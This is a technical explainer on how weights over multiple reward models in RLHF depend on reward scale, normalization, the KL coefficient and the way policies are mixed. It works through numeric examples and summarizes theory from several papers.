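# How the meaning of preference weights depends on reward model scale and normalization

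## What does a weight on a reward model do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model to fit what people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard form. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they adjust the language model so that it is more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

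People care about more than one quality in a response, and the qualities conflict. A frank answer about drug doses may be more helpful than a refusal but less harmless. Developers often handle this with several reward models, each of which gives a response a numerical reward for one quality. They multiply each reward by a weight, add up the results and train the language model on the total. The list of weights is the weight vector, and the total is the weighted sum.

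### Where the rewards come from

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes a language model and attaches a small layer that reads a single number off its internal state at the end of a response. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the numbers to the labels:

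P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. As Lambert points out, only the difference enters the formula, so a reward of 3.2 is meaningless without the reward of another response to the same prompt.

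Some reward models learn from ratings instead. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained one model with ten outputs on two collections of rated responses. Human labelers had scored the first collection from 0 to 4 on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, and OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored the second. The researchers rescaled every attribute to a range of 0 to 100 before training, so a unit of reward is a hundredth of a rating scale, which is a different kind of unit from that of Bradley-Terry reward.

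A single reward model for overall quality would avoid the need to combine rewards, but it hides the trade-off between preferences. If two users prefer one response and a third prefers another, such a model tends to learn the majority's ordering, and the third user's preference is lost. *One Model for All* (2026) describes standard RLHF as an implicit commitment to one average preference chosen by the developer. With separate rewards, whoever chooses the weights sets the trade-off explicitly.

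### The weighted sum as a list of prices

With two rewards, r₁ for helpfulness and r₂ for harmlessness, the weighted sum for a response is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Suppose response A scores 6 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, while response B scores 4 and 6. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, A totals 4.8 and B totals 4.6, so A ranks higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A totals 4.4 and B totals 4.8, so B ranks higher.

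We can predict the flip from the ratio of the weights, without computing the totals. Lowering a response's helpfulness by one unit lowers its total by w₁. To restore the total, harmlessness has to rise by d units, where w₂d = w₁, so d = w₁/w₂. This ratio is the exchange rate, the number of units of harmlessness that make up for the loss of one unit of helpfulness. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the rate is about 2.33. Response A's two-unit lead in helpfulness is then worth about 4.67 units of harmlessness, more than B's four-unit lead, so A wins. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the rate is 1.5, so A's lead is worth only three units and B wins.

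A weight sets how much one unit of its reward adds to the weighted sum, and only the ratios between weights matter when comparing combinations of rewards. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) states that, for two objectives, the weighted sum depends only on the ratio of the weights, up to multiplication by a positive constant. With more rewards, each pair has its own trade-off rate, and these rates multiply. If one unit of helpfulness counts as much as two of harmlessness, and one unit of harmlessness counts as much as three of humor, then one unit of helpfulness counts as much as six of humor. Five weights therefore give four independent trade-off rates.

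Weights are usually non-negative, but they can be negative. Wang and colleagues used a verbosity reward that increases with wordiness, and they gave it a negative weight because many users want less wordy responses. With their example weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, each extra unit of verbosity requires an extra 0.75 units of helpfulness to keep the weighted sum the same.

### How the total changes the policy

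Comparing two finished responses is the simple case. In training, the total acts on the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. If a developer simply maximized the average total, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt. Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for human judgment, and pushing a policy that hard against one tends to exploit its errors. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy away from the model that training started from. It is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over responses that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their starting probability. A coefficient β sets the size of the charge, and training looks for the policy with the highest value of

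average weighted sum − β × divergence from the starting model

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective with weights that sum to 1 and allows other distance measures in place of the divergence.

The best policy has an exact formula, and Lambert gives the derivation in full. Write π₀(y) for the starting probability of a response y to some prompt, and π(y) for its new probability. Dividing the objective by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of

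log(π(y) / π₀(y)) − R(y)/β

which equals the average of the logarithm of π(y) divided by π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β). Those products do not sum to 1 over all responses, so divide each of them by their sum, Z. The result is a proper probability distribution. The quantity to minimize is now the divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z, and log Z does not depend on π at all. A divergence is never below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. Hence the optimum:

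π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The new probability of a response is its starting probability times exp(total / KL coefficient), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *SURF* (2026) gives the same result for two rewards with weights w and 1 − w. Training reaches this optimum only approximately, but the formula shows how the weights define its target. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls the optimum an exponential tilt of the starting model and likens the KL coefficient to the scale parameter in an economist's logit model of choice. A smaller coefficient moves the policy further from the starting model and concentrates it on the responses with the highest totals.

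The role of each weight becomes visible when one divides the formula for response A by the formula for response B. The term Z cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

new log-odds of A over B = starting log-odds + [w₁(r₁(A) − r₁(B)) + w₂(r₂(A) − r₂(B))] / β

Each unit by which A leads in helpfulness adds w₁/β to the log-odds of A over B. In the earlier example, A led by 0.2 in total, so training would multiply the odds of A over B by 1.22 with β at 1 and by 7.4 with β at 0.1. The ratio of the weights still sets the exchange rate between the rewards, while their overall size relative to β sets how strongly the policy responds to the total.

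### Fixing the length of the vector

Doubling every weight has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so researchers fix the overall size of the weights by convention. The most common convention requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which lets people read them as percentages. Directional Preference Alignment, a method by Wang and colleagues, instead requires the squares of the weights to sum to 1, which gives the weight vector unit length. This convention suits negative weights. For example, the pair 0.8 and −0.6 has unit length, but rescaling it to sum to 1 would give the awkward pair 4 and −3.

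Converting between the conventions preserves the exchange rate but not the strength. The pair 0.7 and 0.3 becomes roughly 0.92 and 0.39 at unit length, an increase by a factor of 1.31. A developer who made this switch without changing β would get a policy that responds 31% more strongly to every difference in reward. The factor is 1.41 for equal weights on two rewards, and 1 for a vector with all its weight on one reward. The length did not matter in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, because they did not train with a KL penalty. They generated 16 responses for each prompt and weight vector and trained on the one with the highest total, which stays the same when all the totals are multiplied by a positive constant.

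### Weights and the Pareto front

Every policy that a developer could train is a dot on a chart with average helpfulness on the horizontal axis and average harmlessness on the vertical axis. Many can be ruled out because another policy scores higher on both. The rest form the upper-right edge of the cloud of dots, called the Pareto front, where neither reward can go up without the other going down.

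All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −w₁/w₂, the negative of the exchange rate. Boyd and Lall draw this picture for quantities to be minimized in *Multi-objective least-squares*, lecture slides from Stanford University. For rewards, we move the line up and to the right without changing its slope, and the last point of the cloud it touches has the highest weighted sum. If the front is smooth and bulges outward, the line is tangent to it at that point, so the two have the same slope there. *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) proves this for two objectives and shows that ordering the weights also orders the resulting outcomes.

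Suppose the front is a quarter circle of radius 10 centered on the origin, so that the most helpful policy scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the most harmless policy scores the reverse. Equal weights select the point where both rewards are 7.1. Weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness select the point where helpfulness is 9.2 and harmlessness is 3.9. At that point, harmlessness falls along the front at a rate of 2.33 units per unit of helpfulness gained, which is the ratio of the two weights. The weights set the slope, and the front's shape determines where that slope occurs.

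Sometimes no point on the front has the slope set by the weights. If the slopes along a front run only from −2 to −0.5, the best point for a line with slope −2.33, or any steeper line, is the most helpful end. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found this pile-up at the endpoints when sweeping the weights across a front that bulges outward. A user could move a slider from 0.7 to 0.9 on such a front and see no change. If the front has a hollow in it, no choice of weights reaches the points inside, because the sliding line touches the rims first. In principle, language models avoid this problem because a random choice between two policies is itself a policy, and its average rewards lie on the straight line between theirs, which fills the hollow. A particular trained network may not be able to reproduce that mixture.

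If all weights are positive, no policy can do better than the selected one on one reward without doing worse on another. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) explain in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that a policy that did better on one reward and no worse on the others would have a higher weighted sum. This is no longer guaranteed if a reward has zero weight, because improving that reward doesn't change the sum. With a KL penalty, the guarantee still holds, but only among policies that stay at least as close to the starting model as the selected one does.

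### Who sets the weights

A developer often chooses the weights once, before training, and every user gets the same trade-off. Kim and colleagues observe that a developer may not know which weights to use until the resulting policies exist, so in practice teams train with several combinations and compare the results. They propose computing a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every possible weight vector. This works because similar weight vectors lead to nearly equal totals.

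Other systems let the user choose the weights, through a slider or a line of text. Training a separate model for every setting would cost too much, so Lee and colleagues train a single model that reads the weights from the prompt, in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Wang and colleagues put the weights in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A third group of methods infers a user's weights from their choices in pairwise comparisons of responses.

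The literature tends to describe the weights as the relative importance of the objectives, whoever supplies them. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) and *Meta-Aligner* (2026) both define them this way. Kim and colleagues use the phrase too, but warn that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may find that a policy trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 behaves differently from what they intended. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Multi-objective optimization* adds a condition missing from these definitions, that setting weights on two objectives in advance generally requires the objectives to have a comparable unit.

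If a developer weights helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, one unit of helpfulness is worth 2.33 units of harmlessness. When helpfulness is scored out of 100 and harmlessness is a Bradley-Terry reward, a response that is one point less helpful has to be much safer to make up for it, enough that judges would pick it as the more harmless one 91% of the time. A reader who doesn't know the units of the two rewards can't work out this trade-off from the weights.

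## Why do the same weights choose differently when rewards are rescaled or shifted?

A weight is a price per unit of reward, so changing the unit without changing the weight changes the price. Suppose a developer replaces each reward rᵢ with aᵢrᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is a positive multiplier and bᵢ is a shift. Converting a 0–4 rating to a 0–100 scale uses a multiplier of 25, for example, and subtracting an average is a shift. With the old weights, the new total is

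w₁(a₁r₁ + b₁) + w₂(a₂r₂ + b₂) = w₁a₁r₁ + w₂a₂r₂ + (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂)

The bracket at the end adds the same amount to every response, so it can't change which one has the highest total. The rest is a weighted sum of the original rewards, with effective weights w₁a₁ and w₂a₂ in place of w₁ and w₂. Rescaling therefore changes the exchange rate from w₁/w₂ to w₁a₁/(w₂a₂), even though w₁ and w₂ stay the same.

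Dividing each weight by its reward's multiplier restores the old trade-off. A weight of wᵢ/aᵢ on the new reward has the same effect as a weight of wᵢ on the old one.

### A worked example with three responses

Response A scores 4 on the first reward and 0 on the second, C scores the reverse, and B is a compromise with 2.5 on each. The table shows the effect of tripling the first reward.

| Response | Original rewards | Total with weights 0.5, 0.5 | Rewards after tripling the first | Total with weights 0.5, 0.5 | Total with weights 0.25, 0.75 |
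|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0 | 2 | 12, 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5, 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| C | 0, 4 | 2 | 0, 4 | 2 | 3 |

With equal weights of 0.5, B wins on the original scale, but A wins once the first reward is tripled. In the original units, the effective weights are then 1.5 and 0.5, so one unit of the first reward counts as much as three units of the second. Dividing the first weight by 3 makes B win again. The weights are then 1/6 and 1/2, or 0.25 and 0.75 when rescaled to sum to 1.

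Some changes of scale leave the choice unchanged. B wins as long as one original unit of the first reward counts for between 0.6 and 1.67 units of the second, so at equal weights, multiplying the first reward by 1.5 would not have changed the choice. On the original scale, a user gets B with any weight from 0.375 to 0.625 on the first reward. After the tripling, B requires a weight from 0.167 to 0.357. These ranges don't overlap, so every weight that used to produce B now produces A.

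### The effect in working systems

Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, trained an agent that could go up, right or left, where each direction gave a different pair of rewards. With equal weights the agent learned to go up. With weights of 0.9 on the first reward and 0.1 on the second it went right, and with those weights swapped it went left. When the researchers multiplied the first reward by 20 and trained again, the agent went right under all three settings. Even at a weight of 0.1, the first reward now had an effective weight of 2, more than twice the second reward's 0.9.

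The same problem appeared in a harder task, where a simulated humanoid had to run fast while spending little energy. With the energy penalty ten times as large, the agents trained on weighted sums no longer ran well under any of the weights tried.

Sometimes a developer picks the multiplier by hand. In *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) used two rewards for image generators, one for how well an image matches its prompt and one for aesthetics. They replaced the aesthetic score r with 4r − 2 to give the two rewards a similar range. Subtracting 2 doesn't affect the choice, but multiplying by 4 means that a weight of 0.2 on the converted score is an effective weight of 0.8 on the original. A setting of 80% prompt match and 20% aesthetics therefore weights the two original scores equally.

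Rewards can also differ in scale from the start. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) describes a system that steers a language model with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty while it generates text. Without normalization, a reward's influence is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation among the candidates, because a reward that barely differs between candidates does little to separate them. The measured standard deviations were in a ratio of about 6.4 to 4.5 to 1, so weights of one third each gave predicted shares of influence of about 52%, 39% and 9%, with honesty having the smallest share.

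Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, conclude from such mismatches that reward weights are "an unreliable interface for controlling trade-offs". That is fair when the multipliers are unknown or keep changing, but a developer who knows them can correct the weights exactly by dividing each weight by its reward's multiplier.

### Total scale and the KL coefficient

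The corrected weights in the example restore the choice of B, but not yet the old policy. Weights of 1/6 and 1/2 reproduce the original totals of 2, 2.5 and 2. Scaling them to sum to 1 multiplies them by 1.5, which gives 1/4 and 3/4 and raises the totals to 3, 3.75 and 3. The ranking stays the same, but B's lead grows from 0.5 to 0.75.

With a KL penalty, the probability of a response depends on its total divided by the KL coefficient β, so the policy depends on how far apart the totals are. Suppose the starting model gives the three responses equal probability and β is 1. The original rewards and weights produce a policy that picks B 45% of the time and A and C 27% each. After the tripling, the uncorrected weights produce 72% for A, 27% for B and 1% for C. The corrected weights produce 51% for B. To return B to 45%, the developer must also raise β from 1 to 1.5.

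In general, if the original weights sum to 1, let S be the sum of all the wᵢ/aᵢ. Dividing each wᵢ/aᵢ by S makes the new weights sum to 1 and, apart from shifts, multiplies every total by 1/S. The KL coefficient must be multiplied by 1/S too. Here S is 2/3, so the factor is 1.5.

Multiplying every reward by the same number is equivalent to multiplying every weight by it, so the exchange rates between rewards stay the same, but the strength of the KL penalty relative to the rewards changes. If a reward-scoring pipeline starts reporting all its scores out of 100 instead of out of 10, the policy will behave as though the KL coefficient had been cut to a tenth.

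This is a general feature of adding a fixed penalty to a weighted objective. Gans makes the same point about classifiers trained with different penalties for different kinds of error. Doubling all the error penalties doesn't change the best prediction to report for a given belief, but it makes learning more worthwhile relative to the effort it takes, which stays fixed. *Swiss-Knife* combines the weighted rewards with a second term, based on a tournament between candidates. With normalization, the two terms were about the same size. Without it, they differed by a factor of 524, and the weights had almost no effect. The correlation between the weight requested for a quality and the amount of that quality in the output fell from 0.21, already low, to −0.01.

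Some training procedures discard the scale of the reward, so multiplying the total reward by ten has no effect on the trained policy. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) used such procedures for some of the policies in *PoEM*, and these policies moved about equally far from the starting model whatever the reward was. Multiplying only one of the rewards in the total by ten still changes the exchange rate between that reward and the others.

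### When shifts cancel and when they don't

The shifts dropped out of the first derivation because every response received the same constant, but they also drop out when the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a reward model adds 10 points to every answer to a cooking question and subtracts 5 from every answer to a chemistry question. Answers to the cooking question compete only with each other, so the extra 10 points don't change their ranking. With equal weights, the totals of A, B and C on the cooking question would be 7, 7.5 and 7, and B would still lead by 0.5.

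The KL penalty doesn't change this. If every total for a prompt rises by c, then every term π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) and the normalizing sum Z grow by the same factor, exp(c/β), which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves more generally that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same optimal policy.

Such a shift can still distort weights fitted to data. Hamidieh and colleagues use scored responses to many prompts to estimate which weighted sum of known rewards best reproduces a new reward. They first subtract each prompt's average from every reward, because otherwise the fitted weights would partly reflect differences between prompts, which don't affect the policy.

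Multipliers that vary by prompt don't cancel this way. If a procedure doubles a reward on one prompt and halves it on another, the effective weight is four times as high on the first prompt as on the second, and no single correction to the weight works for both prompts.

Shifts matter when a later step, such as dividing by the maximum, depends on the absolute level of a reward. If two responses score 8 and 10 for clarity, dividing by the maximum gives 0.8 and 1, a gap of 0.2. If 6 is first subtracted from both, the scores are 2 and 4, and the same division gives 0.5 and 1, a gap of 0.5. The shift has changed the multiplier from 1/10 to 1/4, so the effective weight of clarity is 2.5 times as high.

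This can reverse a decision. Suppose the less clear response leads by 0.3 on a second reward with the same weight. It wins under the first procedure, because 0.3 is more than 0.2, but loses under the second. Dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest scores would avoid the problem, because a shift doesn't change that difference.

Shifts also affect fixed cutoffs. A developer who discards every response with a total below 5 will keep more answers to the cooking question than to the chemistry question, even if the answers are equally good.

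### Curved transformations

Rescaling and shifting a reward are both straight-line transformations. A straight-line transformation changes every gap between scores by the same factor, so one corrected weight can undo it. Some procedures instead apply a curve, such as a square or a logarithm. An increasing curve preserves how each reward alone ranks the responses, but it stretches some gaps more than others.

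Squaring both rewards in the three-response example turns A into (16, 0), B into (6.25, 6.25) and C into (0, 16). With weights that sum to 1, B always totals 6.25. A totals 16 times the first weight and C totals 16 times the second, so the higher of the two is always at least 8. No choice of weights can make B the top choice again, because B now lies in a hollow of the Pareto front that the sliding line can't reach.

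For small differences, the effective weight is the nominal weight times the slope of the curve at that point. A developer can choose a weight that restores the old exchange rate at one level of reward, but it will be wrong at levels where the slope differs.

A developer may want the exchange rate to change. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the raw Bradley-Terry reward too strongly rewards improvements to responses that are already good. Suppose one response beats a good reference response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. People would see little difference between the two, but with β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10. They therefore use log σ(r − r_ref), the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, which multiplies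 the odds by only 1.01.

The slope of the curve is 0.88 for a response two units below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.12 two units above it. At the same nominal weight, a small increase in reward therefore counts about seven times as much for the weak response as for the strong one.

In their example with two rewards, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both responses, because the second response's excellent score makes up for its poor one. But the sum of the transformed rewards favors the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8 in odds. In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed rewards produced better models than the raw ones.

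The curve also makes prompt-specific shifts matter again, since adding 10 to a reward moves it to a flatter part of the curve. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues cancel the shift by subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, which contains the same shift. How much a unit of reward counts then depends on the reference. For harmlessness they used canned refusals, and for helpfulness they used an estimate of the 85th-percentile reward among the starting model's own responses. A weaker reference for one quality would lower that quality's effective weight for every response.

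### Hidden scales in mixed policies

Instead of adding up rewards before training, a developer can train one policy per reward and combine the policies while they generate text. Changing the trade-off then requires no new training. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this by raising each policy's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. The scale of the rewards still matters, even though no reward appears in this calculation, because each policy's probabilities depend on the scale of the reward it was trained on.

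Suppose policy i is the optimum for reward rᵢ with its own KL coefficient βᵢ, and both policies began from the same model π₀. Writing ∝ for "proportional to", we have

πᵢ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/βᵢ)

Now raise the two policies to the powers v₁ and v₂, which sum to 1, and multiply them. The two powers of π₀ combine into a single π₀, and the exponents add up:

π₁(y)^v₁ · π₂(y)^v₂ ∝ π₀(y) · exp(v₁r₁(y)/β₁ + v₂r₂(y)/β₂)

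If both KL coefficients from training equal β, the exponent is the weighted sum of the rewards divided by β, so the mixture is exactly the target policy for training on that sum. If they differ, the effective weight of each reward is vᵢ/βᵢ, its weight divided by its KL coefficient.

If the first policy has a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and the second 0.3, mixing them half and half gives effective weights of 5 and 1.67, a ratio of three to one. The first policy has more influence on the mixture because its weaker penalty let it move further for each unit of reward. This is the same distortion as tripling the first reward. In the three-response example, with equal starting probabilities, it makes A the most likely response instead of B.

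The remedy is to multiply each intended weight by its policy's KL coefficient and rescale the results to sum to 1. For intended weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and KL coefficients of 0.1 and 0.3, the mixing weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The mixture then matches a policy trained on equally weighted rewards with a KL coefficient of 0.2, which is the average of the two coefficients under the intended weights.

The mixing weights have to sum to something other than 1 to reach a different strength. In the formula that Hamidieh and colleagues give for this case, the product also includes the starting model, raised to the power of 1 minus the sum of the other exponents. To match a coefficient of 0.1 in the example, the two policies would need exponents of 0.5 and 1.5, and the starting model would need an exponent of −1.

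The same algebra applies to a single policy. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) proves that if a policy is trained with KL coefficient β, the policy for any other coefficient on the same reward is a mixture of that policy and the starting model. Raising the trained policy to the power λ and the starting model to the power 1 − λ produces the policy for a coefficient of β/λ, so an even mixture doubles the coefficient. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies this to image generators, where a λ above 1 imitates a weaker KL penalty than the one used in training.

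The derivations by Shi and colleagues, Liang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all use the same KL strength for every policy. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) states that the product gives the optimum for the weighted rewards if the policies share a starting model and a KL coefficient. Policies from different developers are unlikely to meet this condition. Shi and colleagues combined three public models, one of which had learned by imitating examples and so had no KL coefficient. Nearly equal weights gave a coding score of 22, lower than any of the three models achieved alone. Putting 0.75 on the coding model and 0.1 and 0.15 on the others gave 45, higher than any of them alone. The models also differed in size and training data, so hidden scales may be only part of the explanation, but the weights clearly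 were not shares of a known quantity.

A published KL coefficient can be misleading because some developers restart the KL penalty during training, so that it measures distance from the current policy instead of the original model. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k rounds of such training have the same optimum as a single round with a coefficient of β/k. A policy trained for three rounds at 0.3 should therefore be treated in a mixture as though its coefficient were 0.1. In the paper's experiments, the two methods matched on the reward model's score, but restarts led to better true quality than a lower coefficient did.

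When the coefficients βᵢ are unknown, a developer can estimate the mixing weights from the policies themselves. The log of the ratio between a policy's probability and the starting model's equals the reward divided by βᵢ, up to a constant for each prompt. Hamidieh and colleagues fit a new reward to these log-ratios, so the fitted weights account for the unknown coefficients. The theory held up reasonably well in their tests on a small language model. When they had trained the policies on reward models with a KL penalty, mixing the policies with the known weights of a combined reward achieved 78% to 108% of the gain from training on that reward directly. When the training recipe had discarded the reward's scale, the mixtures were too weak until the researchers strengthened them.

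A separate error arises because the formulas describe probabilities of whole responses, but practical systems mix the policies one token, or word fragment, at a time. Kurennoy and colleagues give an example with two policies that both assign probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8 to the two possible first tokens. The policies also agree on what follows the first of these tokens, but they disagree sharply on what follows the second. The product over whole responses gives each first token a probability of 1/2, because few continuations of the second token are likely under both policies. Mixing token by token leaves the second token's probability at 5/8. Correcting the weights for the KL coefficients doesn't remove this error. Kurennoy and colleagues instead generate several responses and accept or reject each according to how much the policies disagreed over its tokens.

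Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid dependence on reward scale by limiting how far each reward may move the policy, measured by KL divergence from the current policy. The algorithm then computes the coefficient that meets each limit. When they multiplied a reward by 20, its coefficient also rose 20-fold, and the agent in the three-way choice kept its original behavior under all three settings. A limit five times as large gives a reward more influence, but the user can't work out from the limits how many units of one reward the policy will give up for a unit of another.

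## Why do learned reward models have no common unit?

A developer who knows the conversion factor can correct a weight for a change of unit with one division. Reward models that learn from human comparisons don't come with a conversion factor. Their scale results from training and depends on how consistently the labelers chose, as well as on several choices that developers make for reasons other than setting the scale.

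### What comparisons leave open

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so no number of labels can reveal a reward shift shared by every response to a prompt. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) concludes that the scores are not identifiable without an extra constraint. One such constraint is that the scores for each prompt average zero.

The training method in *Direct Preference Optimization* relies on the freedom to add the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt without changing the predicted preferences. It writes the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities plus a term for each prompt that is hard to compute. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can train a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model.

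Such shifts are harmless in a weighted sum, but multiplying the rewards by a constant is not. Tripling a reward gap of 1 raises the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response from 73% to 95%, a difference developers can detect with enough labels. Comparisons therefore fix a scale, but that scale depends on the labelers as well as on the responses.

### Choice noise as the unit

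Suppose responses differ in some underlying quality q, and labelers make mistakes. A simple model of their choices is

P(A preferred to B) = σ((q(A) − q(B)) / τ)

where τ is the amount of noise. A large τ brings every choice close to a coin flip. The Bradley-Terry formula has no τ in it, so training on these choices yields r = q/τ, apart from shifts. One unit of reward is the difference in quality at which these particular labelers pick the better response 73% of the time.

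Two teams might train harmlessness models on the same pairs of responses. For one typical pair, the first team's careful labelers pick the safer response 90% of the time, and the second team's hurried labelers pick it 70% of the time. The first model learns a reward gap of 2.20 between the two responses, and the second learns a gap of 0.85. A developer who replaced the first model with the second and kept the same weight would cut the effective weight of harmlessness by a factor of 2.6, although both models rank the responses identically.

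*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as equivalent to a labeler who forms an impression of each response, equal to its reward plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher impression. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, whose width is fixed in advance, and that width is the unit of reward. Chess ratings use the same formula, but a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one, so one unit of Bradley-Terry reward is about 174 rating points.

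The same ambiguity arises when a developer infers one user's weights from that user's choices, because the choice probabilities depend only on the weights divided by the noise (*The Missing Coefficients*, 2026).

### What each kind of data can determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much unlimited data would reveal about a reward. They treat a data source as a function that turns the true reward into data. If two rewards produce the same data, no learning method can tell them apart. This ambiguity is harmless for a given application if rewards that produce the same data always lead to the same result, such as the same best policy.

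They consider an agent that moves from state to state and collects a reward for each transition. A trajectory is a complete run from a starting state, and a fragment is a finite piece of a run. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way, discounted by a further factor of γ at each step.

One ambiguity that recurs in the results is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a complete trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. If Φ has the same value k at every starting state, the return of every trajectory falls by k, so comparisons between trajectories don't change.

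The table lists the main theorems, where "up to" means that the named changes to the reward would not affect the data. No data source determines the reward of transitions that can never occur in its data.

| Data source | What it determines | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, with known noise | The reward itself | 3.8 |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories, with known noise | The reward up to shaping with equal Φ at all starting states | 3.9 |
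| Noiseless ordering of fragments | In some environments, the reward up to a positive multiplier; in others, only up to any increasing transformation that keeps zero at zero | 3.10 |
| Noiseless ordering of trajectories | At most, the reward up to a positive multiplier and shaping with equal Φ at all starting states | 3.11 |
| Preferences between gambles over trajectories | The reward up to a positive multiplier and shaping with equal Φ at all starting states | 3.12 |
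| The policy of a noisy expert, with known noise | The reward up to any shaping, and up to moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average | 3.3 |
| The policy of a perfect expert who uses every optimal action | The reward up to any change that keeps the same actions optimal | 3.2 |

Noisy comparisons turn out to be more informative than perfect ones. A labeler who never errs reveals only which option is better, while the error rate of a noisy labeler reveals by how much. In the proof of Theorem 3.8, the labeler compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. If P is the probability of preferring the transition, its reward is

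R = τ · log(P / (1 − P))

The noise τ multiplies the recovered rewards, so their scale is only as accurate as the assumed value of τ. If a developer assumes τ = 1 when it is really 2, all the recovered rewards will be half as large as they should be.

The measured gaps also depend on the shape of the noise. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal the size of a gap in this way. Suppose the labelers' errors follow a normal distribution, scaled so that labelers choose correctly 84% of the time when the quality gap is 1. They then choose correctly 99.87% of the time when the gap is 3. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices gives reward gaps of 1.67 and 6.61, so a quality gap three times as large becomes a reward gap nearly four times as large.

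For a language model, we can treat the prompt as the starting state and the whole response as a single action. Labelers compare responses to the same prompt, never responses to different prompts or a response with an empty one worth zero. Noisy comparisons with known noise therefore determine the reward up to a separate shift for each prompt. Theorem 3.9 leaves only one shift overall because its comparisons cross starting states. Noiseless comparisons determine much less, because each response has only one reward and there are no sums to compare. Any increasing transformation of the reward then fits the data equally well, even a different one for each prompt.

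Skalse and colleagues find that most of these data sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in a fixed environment. An unknown positive multiplier on the reward doesn't matter there, because it doesn't change which policy is optimal. But in a weighted sum of two rewards, unknown multipliers leave the rewards' relative scale unknown. Data that suffice for optimizing either reward alone can therefore fail to determine which policy is optimal for a given pair of weights.

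### How labelers and losses change the scale

Labelers express stronger preferences in some datasets than in others. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons, labeled from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). One vendor supplied the labelers for general, science and coding prompts, and another supplied those for prompts in languages other than English. The labels had a standard deviation of 2.04 on general prompts but 1.70 on multilingual ones, where labelers more often called a response only slightly better. The researchers suggest that the first vendor may have trained its labelers to give stronger judgments, which would widen the spread even if the responses differed no more in quality. They also suggest that easier prompts may have made the multilingual responses more alike in quality.

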